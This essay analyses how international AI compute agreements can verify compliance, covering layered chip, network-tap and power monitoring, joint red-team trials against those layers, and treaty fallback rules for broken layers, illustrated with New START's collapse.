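The consultancy Primatech warns that a safeguard may count as an independent layer in one scenario but not in another, and that mistakes about this are common.

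### An acceptance procedure for AI verification

A reviewer can combine these tests, starting with a violation described in enough detail to judge whether a layer caught it in time. Suppose the Prover trains a forbidden model for 60 days on 2,000 chips that it reports as idle. A layer detects this if it gives the Verifier reason to investigate before the 60 days end.

The designer first shows that each layer would detect the violation by itself when everything works. The reviewer then removes the shared elements in the dependency map one at a time. Removing an element means giving the Prover control of it rather than switching it off, because the Verifier would notice an outage.

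In the hypothetical design below, the Verifier checks signed chip records on its own computer, while one trusted cluster analyses the logs from the taps and power sensors. The same seals, cameras and inspectors protect all the equipment at the site. The fourth layer is a whistleblower programme.

| Element handed to the Prover | Chip records | Taps | Power sensors | Whistleblowers | Layers that still detect |
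|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Detect | Detect | Detect | Detect | 4 |
| Chips' signing key | Miss | Detect | Detect | Detect | 3 |
| Trusted cluster | Detect | Miss | Miss | Detect | 2 |
| Seals, cameras and inspectors | Miss | Miss | Miss | Detect | 1 |

The reviewer credits only the layers that still detect the violation in the worst row. The designer would have claimed four layers, but only the whistleblower programme gets credit, and only if the designer can show that a report would reach the Verifier within 60 days. Otherwise, no layer gets credit, and the site's physical protection is a single point of failure.

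The table also helps to choose repairs. A second trusted cluster would improve the third row but leave the worst one unchanged. A power meter outside the Prover's fence, guarded by different people, could raise the worst row to two. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, the hidden job uses up to 3 megawatts, so at a 100-megawatt site the Verifier would have to predict legitimate power use to within 3%. The meter would count only against the stated violation, not against training on chips that the Prover declares as answering users' requests.

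Removing one element at a time shows whether the design can survive one failure. If the agreement requires the design to survive two, the reviewer also has to remove pairs, using the minimal cut sets to find the dangerous ones. Twelve shared elements make only 66 pairs, so this is manageable. When the reviewer and designer disagree about a cell, the cell should count as a miss until the designer documents a convincing reason to change it.

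### What single-layer attacks leave out

A table like this consists of arguments, and some will be wrong. Red teams can find the errors, but not if each team attacks only one layer.

Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp measured a chip's supply current from outside, while Rahman and Tajdari used the chip's own telemetry. Diluted low-rank adaptation often escaped detection in both studies, so the two methods may share this weakness. But the studies used different recordings, so their results can't show whether any one training run would have escaped both methods.

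Evasions that work separately may not work together. To hide from a tap, a Prover might divide a job so that little data crosses the cables, but this could slow the training and require more chips, which a power sensor might detect. Or the same change might evade both layers with no extra effort. Testers can only find out by trying the evasion while both layers are running.

Each single-layer test also rules out some attacks by assumption. Kimpson assumed that the operator couldn't touch the current probe, and a team testing a tap might assume that nobody can open its case. Both assumptions are sensible, but they may depend on the same guards. Every layer could then pass its own test without anyone having tested whether the guards can be bribed.

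### Designing a joint trial

A joint trial runs all the technical layers at once while one red team tries to commit a stated violation on a fixed budget. Suppose a test site has 64 chips in eight servers. The team has five days to complete 2,000 chip-hours of training, about a quarter of the site's capacity over that time, while declaring that the chips are idle or answering users. The team must hand over the trained model at the end, because otherwise it could escape detection by doing hardly any training.

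The budget might be 60 working days and a fixed sum for equipment, which the team can use on any layer or on anything the layers share. The organisers should give the team the design documents, since a state could probably obtain them. In separate runs, they can also hand over a shared element, such as administrator rights on the trusted cluster, to check a row of the acceptance table without weeks of work on a break-in.

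The organisers should let each attempt continue after the first alarm, so that they can learn whether the other layers would have missed it. Each layer's analysts should record their verdicts before they see anyone else's, because one team's alarm would make the others look harder. The organisers should also fix the alarm thresholds in advance and include some compliant runs without telling the analysts which ones.

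An experiment by Kimpson shows why the compliant runs matter. When he gave his monitor an incomplete record of the declared work, it was in alarm 99.97% of the time when the chip was idle, as the operator had declared. It was also already in alarm at the start of 164 of the 188 episodes of hidden training, so counting any active alarm as a detection would have counted all 164 as detected. An alarm should therefore count only if it starts after the violation does.

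The trial also needs undisguised violations as a control, like the known training job that exposed one of Kimpson's faulty monitors. That monitor flagged only 0.17% of the training.

The invented record below shows what a 60-day trial might produce. The taps and sensors again share a trusted cluster.

| Method | Chip records | Taps | Power sensors | Days spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training (control) | Detect | Detect | Detect | 1 |
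| Training with little traffic between servers | Detect | Miss | Detect | 12 |
| Training slowed to resemble declared work | Detect | Detect | Miss | 9 |
| Both disguises together | Detect | Miss | Detect | 5 |
| Altered alarm thresholds on the trusted cluster | Detect | Miss | Miss | 20 |
| Altered thresholds and a stolen signing key | Miss | Miss | Miss | 13 |

Two separate red teams might have reported that they could defeat the taps in 12 days and the sensors in 9. In the joint trial, those two disguises didn't work together, but an attack on the cluster defeated both layers. The team needed the whole budget to defeat all three. A 50-day trial would have ended with no joint failure, so the organisers should always report the budget alongside the result.

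The record should count each method once, however many times the team used it. After finding the last method, the team could have repeated it 100 times and pushed the measured joint miss rate close to 100%. To estimate a rate or a correlation, the organisers would have to draw attempts at random from a list of evasions fixed beforehand.

Even if none of 40 randomly sampled attempts escaped all the layers, the true joint miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 7%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a joint miss, or 41 years of five-day runs at one site. A joint trial therefore can't confirm the very low rates that the product rule gives. It is better suited to finding mistakes in the acceptance table.

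A trial reveals less about the personnel layers. The organisers can send a test report through the whistleblower programme and time how long it takes to reach the Verifier, but they can't reproduce the fear or loyalty that might keep a real witness silent.

### What the 2026 pilots test

In 2025 Baker and colleagues listed pilot programmes and red teaming among the field's remaining needs. Work on both had begun by late 2026, but most of what is known about the pilots comes from their developers.

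Amodo describes the taps in its pilot as part of a recomputation system, so a test would produce one verdict, not separate verdicts from two layers. Amodo says it is also working on power analysis, memory wipes and network traffic fingerprinting, but presents these as separate projects. Its account includes no miss rates or false alarm rates.

Amodo gives three examples of claims that verification might support: that chips are running models but not training them, that the model in use is a specific one that has passed certain tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. A joint trial would attempt a different violation for each claim. Amodo says developers need guidance from companies and governments on which claims matter most.

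Lucid Computing's testbed comes closer to what a reviewer would want because its red team controls the test plan, according to the developers. But that control alone doesn't make the trial a joint test of the layers. A reviewer should ask whether the red team may attack several mechanisms in the same run, whether it may attack what they share, and whether the published results will show which mechanisms missed each attempt.

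Kimpson published detection rates in his November 2026 study and released the data. Amodo hosted the H200 chip he used, so the company has experience with both current probes and network taps. Adding a tap to his experiment would not make it a joint trial, because training on one chip produced no traffic between servers for a tap to record. A joint trial would need a job large enough to spread across several servers, with a probe on every chip the red team might use.

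## What an agreement should provide when a layer is found broken

Sooner or later, a joint trial, an academic paper or a defector will reveal that one of the layers doesn't work. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024, about one a week, in Intel's and AMD's Confidential Computing and related security hardware. Many such flaws may be too minor to defeat a verification layer, but the attestation attacks of 2025 were serious enough to do so. The parties should decide in advance how to respond, because once a flaw comes to light, each side will suspect the other of having used it.

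### Losing one layer of three

Take three layers that miss 20%, 30% and 40% of violations for separate reasons, with a 2% chance that a shared failure defeats all three. The share of violations that escape is

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times (0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.4) \approx 4.4\%$$

If the first layer turns out to be broken, this becomes

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times (0.3 \times 0.4) \approx 13.8\%$$

To get back to 4.4% with the two remaining layers, the Verifier has to reduce the second layer's miss rate from 30% to 6%. Whether extra inspections can achieve this depends on why the second layer misses violations. If it checks random samples and misses violations only by chance, about 2.3 times as many checks would be enough. But if a third of its misses are violations that its method can never detect, its miss rate can't fall below 10%, and at least 5.9% of violations will still escape.

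The Verifier could add a temporary measure instead. To restore the old level, that measure would have to be as good as the lost layer and fail independently of the other two. A measure that missed half of all violations would lower the figure only to 7.9%.

The flaw may also affect more than one layer. If the second layer has the same faulty component as the first, the Verifier has only the third left, and 41.2% of violations escape.

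### From the report of a flaw to the re-check

The agreement should start with a duty to report flaws, binding on both governments, their companies and the Verifier's staff. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives a party 36 hours to acknowledge another party's concern and five days to answer it, while the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an answer. The draft treaty's deadlines apply only after another party has raised a concern, but a reporting clause could also apply them to a party that finds a flaw itself, with 36 hours to give notice and five days to supply the evidence. The evidence should let other experts reproduce the flaw on a test device.

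A technical body must then judge the report in confidence, because a description of the flaw is also a guide to exploiting it. Under the draft treaty, the coalition's technical body can hold closed sessions on a dispute. But it must also share everything it learns with the United States and China, so if an American engineer reported a flaw in the monitoring of Chinese data centres, the body would have to tell China how to evade the monitoring. It would be safer to tell both governments immediately which layer can no longer be relied on, and to withhold how to exploit the flaw until substitutes are in place.

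If the body confirms the flaw, the Verifier suspends reliance on the layer, meaning it no longer counts a lack of alerts from the layer as evidence of compliance. It should keep the equipment running, since a broken tap may still detect violations by a careless Prover. The suspension should also cover every other layer that the dependency map connects to the faulty element.

Someone must have the power to suspend a broken layer. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so a Prover could block the suspension of a layer that it was secretly defeating. The draft's emergency rule partly addresses this by letting the head of the body change certain limits, such as the training thresholds, immediately and for thirty days. The rule doesn't cover the methods for monitoring chips, but the parties could extend it to them and agree that neither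 country may use its veto during the thirty days.

Substitute measures should take effect at the same moment as the suspension, so the parties need to agree on them beforehand. In early 1963, as War on the Rocks recounts, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the category that needed inspections. Two governments negotiating extra inspections in the week after a flaw came to light would probably have as much trouble agreeing.

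The agreement should list substitutes for each layer, such as inspectors on site around the clock, more frequent reruns or a second set of power meters. It could also limit how fast data moves between chips. The draft treaty permits such limits. According to its commentary, training with the algorithms of 2025 needs much higher bandwidth than running a finished model, so a data centre with slow cables could still answer users' requests but could hardly train a large model.

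Challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites, would be a weak substitute under the draft's present rules. Each country faces at most 20 a year, and the United States and China must both approve every one, even on their own territory. A fallback clause could grant a fixed number of extra visits that need no approval. The inspectors and equipment for any substitute have to be ready before the flaw appears, and a reviewer should check that the substitute doesn't share the fault.

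The deadline for repairing a layer should be shorter than the time it takes to carry out the violation the layer is meant to catch. If a forbidden training run takes 60 days and the layer is back after 30, a run that began on the day the layer failed still faces full monitoring for its second half. A repaired layer shouldn't count again until it has passed a new joint trial.

The last clause covers re-checking the past, which should go back to the earliest date on which anyone could have exploited the flaw. That may be long before the report; the weak-key flaw in Infineon's library went unnoticed for about five years. Suppose the Verifier had put the chance of cheating during the affected period at 10%, and no layer raised an alarm. If all three layers in the example had been working, the lack of alarms would have lowered that chance to about 0.5%. With the first layer broken, the chance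 falls only to 1.5%, and a Prover that knew about the flaw was more likely to cheat in the first place.

The Verifier needs old evidence to reduce this doubt. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover might protect confidential data by storing it only briefly, perhaps for days, but that would make it impossible to rerun work from last spring. Longer storage would add little cost. They estimate that storing users' data for a month costs roughly 0.02% as much as processing it with a large AI model, so storing it for a year would cost about 0.2%.

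As a compromise, the Verifier could randomly sample hashes of all the data, as with the gateway, and require the Prover to keep only the matching records for longer. Any part of the period that the Verifier can't re-check should be recorded as unverified rather than compliant.

### Broken seals and the end of New START

The IAEA relies on more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures quoted in the draft treaty. With so many devices, some will fail when nobody is cheating. If a seal breaks or a camera stops, and no second device covers the gap, inspectors can measure the nuclear material again and compare it with the records, so the failure doesn't have to lead to an accusation.

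The IAEA can re-measure uranium after a gap in monitoring because the material is still there to weigh. Re-measurement can't show what a workshop made while the camera was off, which was the agency's difficulty with centrifuge parts in Iran. Computation presents a similar difficulty, since a chip that has finished a training run looks the same as one that has been answering questions. Inspectors therefore have to rely on stored records to establish what the chips did.

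New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear weapons, shows the risk of having no fallback. It had a confidential forum for technical disputes, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. In February 2012, for example, the two sides agreed to take unresolved questions about demonstrations of missile telemetry (the data a missile transmits during a test flight) to the commission, according to a text on a US Government website (2012). But the commission could help only while both governments were willing to use it.

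The United States and Russia halted New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They extended the treaty by five years in February 2021 (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2022) but never resumed the inspections. In August 2022 Russia withdrew its sites from inspection, arguing that Western sanctions and flight bans kept its own inspectors from travelling to the United States. It called off a meeting of the treaty's commission that November and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

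Inspections had stopped almost three years before 2023, when Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) says they ended. The 2023 suspension ended the exchange of data, although both governments said they still observed the limits on numbers. New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump had declined to extend it, calling it badly negotiated and "grossly violated", according to Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). After nearly six years without inspections, the two sides had no agreed way to settle that accusation.

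Nothing had replaced New START by late September 2026. Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to start new talks quickly and restore contact between their armed forces. Washington wanted China included, and China refused. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

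New START thus lost its inspections, then its data exchange and finally its limits, over six years. The pandemic was a good reason to pause inspections. But the two sides had no fixed date for resuming them and no agreed substitute if they didn't resume, so the pause could become permanent without either government announcing it. A fallback clause might have made Russia choose sooner between readmitting inspectors and openly breaking the treaty, though it would not have forced Russia to readmit them or prevented the war in Ukraine.

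### The power-off rule and the cost of new chips

The draft treaty has a much stronger fallback. Article VII requires the AI hardware to be powered off if the technical body judges that current methods can't provide sufficient assurance. Inspectors, or another approved method, must then continually confirm that it stays off.

Checking that chips are off is easier than checking what a running chip is computing. A data centre that normally draws 100 megawatts should draw very little when its chips are off, so an outside meter would reveal even a few hundred chips running in secret. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, complete shutdown is the last resort and should remain reliable even when every other method leaves doubt, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

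But the rule doesn't help when the broken layer is the one meant to find hidden data centres, because nobody knows what to switch off. The veto in the draft treaty also applies here, so the country whose chips would be switched off could overrule the technical body. Article VII mentions remote deactivation by the Executive Council as another option, but this depends on security features built into the chips or added to them. If those features are what failed, the Prover may be able to ignore the command.

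Baker and colleagues propose a more gradual response to ambiguous findings, and much of it could also apply to broken layers. The Verifier could first take more random samples at the doubtful sites and assign more analysts to them. Next, it could let its compliance tests reveal more information than usual, or have people inspect the Prover's declarations directly, starting with the Prover's own employees and only later using the Verifier's. Some or all of the Prover's computing clusters would be turned off only in extreme cases.

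Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, to stop a Prover from committing many ambiguous violations that add up to a serious one. Such penalties would be inappropriate after an honest report of a flaw, because a broken layer is not evidence that anyone cheated.

None of these responses repairs the layer. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but hardware flaws usually last as long as the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They chose that number because one study estimated that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. At the same price, replacing the 20.2 million frontier AI chips cited in *How to Catch a GPU* would cost about $600 billion.

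A 30-day repair deadline is realistic for a firmware bug but not for a flaw in the silicon. The draft treaty cites a 2024 estimate that on-chip mechanisms able to withstand capable states would take two to five years to develop. According to its commentary, retrofitting existing chips might take only one to two years if the authorities already know where the chips are. For a hardware flaw, the deadline should instead apply to installing another layer of similar strength. The owners could then replace the flawed chips gradually, since AI chips typically last only a few years.

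### Hidden flaws and invented ones

A duty to report a flaw is hard to enforce against a government that would like to use it. The same equipment may monitor both rivals, so a state that finds a flaw can either report it to protect itself against cheating by its rival, or keep quiet and use the flaw to cheat.

Suppose a state gains G if it exploits a flaw without being caught, but faces a penalty L if the other side discovers the flaw and proves that the state knew. If the chance of discovery and proof is 30%, the state benefits from hiding the flaw unless L is more than 2.3 times G. If the chance is 60%, a penalty just over two-thirds of G is enough to remove that benefit. A Verifier may find it easier to raise the chance of discovery than to get rival governments to accept heavier penalties.

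One way to find broken layers is to pay people to search for flaws. Baker and colleagues found that companies rarely offer outside researchers more than $100,000 for even the most serious hardware flaws, far less than such a flaw might be worth to a state. The agreement could fund larger rewards and let researchers report directly to the technical body. Staff might also reveal flaws that their government is hiding. The agreement could make concealing a flaw a violation in itself, so that the Verifier wouldn't also have to prove what the Prover did with it.

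Swiss intelligence set at least one precedent for keeping silent about a known flaw. It knew for decades that Crypto AG's machines were compromised, and it benefited. A clear case of a government inventing a technical flaw to escape inspection is harder to find. Russia's 2022 complaint about travel restrictions comes closest, though it concerned access rather than equipment and may have been partly sincere.

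A Prover gains nothing by inventing a flaw if the substitute is at least as likely as the suspended layer to catch the Prover cheating. For instance, if the Prover claims that the network taps are leaking its secrets, the taps might be removed, but inspectors and extra reruns would replace them the same day. The technical body should also have to reproduce the flaw within a set time, and if it does not, the suspended layer should return.

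The Verifier can also abuse the process by exaggerating a flaw to get its inspectors into a rival's data centres. War on the Rocks warns that each additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, such as how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. Applying the substitutes to both countries whenever both use the layer would discourage such exaggeration, but less so if one country has far more to hide.

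Making the substitutes burdensome also punishes honest reports. A company that expects months of intrusive inspection after reporting a bug may decide not to look for bugs. The parties could reduce this problem by sharing the cost of the substitutes and promising not to hold a prompt report against whoever made it.

### Shutting down or running under heavier inspection

An automatic shutdown leaves a Prover no time to exploit a flaw, and the parties don't have to agree on anything while the flaw remains unfixed. But it is expensive. Turning off 4 million H100s for a month would cost about $5.8 billion at $2 an hour each, the rental price Baker and colleagues use in another calculation. After 21 months, the shutdown would have cost as much as replacing all the chips.

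For a rough comparison, suppose there is a 1% chance that the Prover attempts a violation during that month. In the example, 13.8% of violations escape detection after the first layer is lost, so keeping the chips running carries about a 0.14% chance of an undetected violation. The shutdown is worth its price only if such a violation would do more than about $4.2 trillion in damage. If extra inspections bring the escape rate back down to 4.4%, that threshold rises to about $13 trillion. If there are no extra inspections and news of the flaw makes an attempt ten times as likely, the threshold falls to $420 billion.

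The right choice therefore depends on the agreement's purpose. The draft treaty aims to prevent human extinction, which can justify a power-off rule at almost any financial cost. Parties to an agreement about testing models before release might reasonably keep the chips running.

Automatic shutdown also makes the incentive problems worse. An honest company that reported a flaw would lose its income, so it would have a strong reason to keep quiet. A state with few AI chips could wait to reveal a flaw until a shutdown would hurt its rival most. With security flaws turning up about once a week, even a careful technical body might order shutdowns often enough for the parties to abandon the agreement.

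A better default is to keep the chips running under heavier inspection for a short, fixed period, with the next step taking effect automatically if the layer hasn't been restored by then. The table applies this to the example with suggested responses, but the parties would have to choose their own.

| Layers that still count | Violations that escape | Response |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 4.4% | Normal operation |
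| The second and third | 13.8% | Heavier inspection for 30 days, then slow cables between chips |
| Only the third | 41.2% | Slow cables immediately, then power-off after 30 days |
| None | 100% | Power-off immediately |

The agreement should tie each response to the number of layers left. The percentages show why the responses become stricter, but rival states could argue for months about whether a miss rate is 20% or 35%. An acceptance test like the one for independence would already have established which layers count. Slow cables are the right response only for rules on training. If the rule forbids a certain model from answering users, the Verifier needs a different restriction, because the model could still run over slow cables.

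The deadline must depend on who is causing the delay. If the Prover blocks the installation of new taps, its chips should be switched off on the original date. If the Verifier is late in delivering the taps, the inspections should continue and the chips should stay on, because otherwise the Verifier could shut down its rival's data centres by working slowly.
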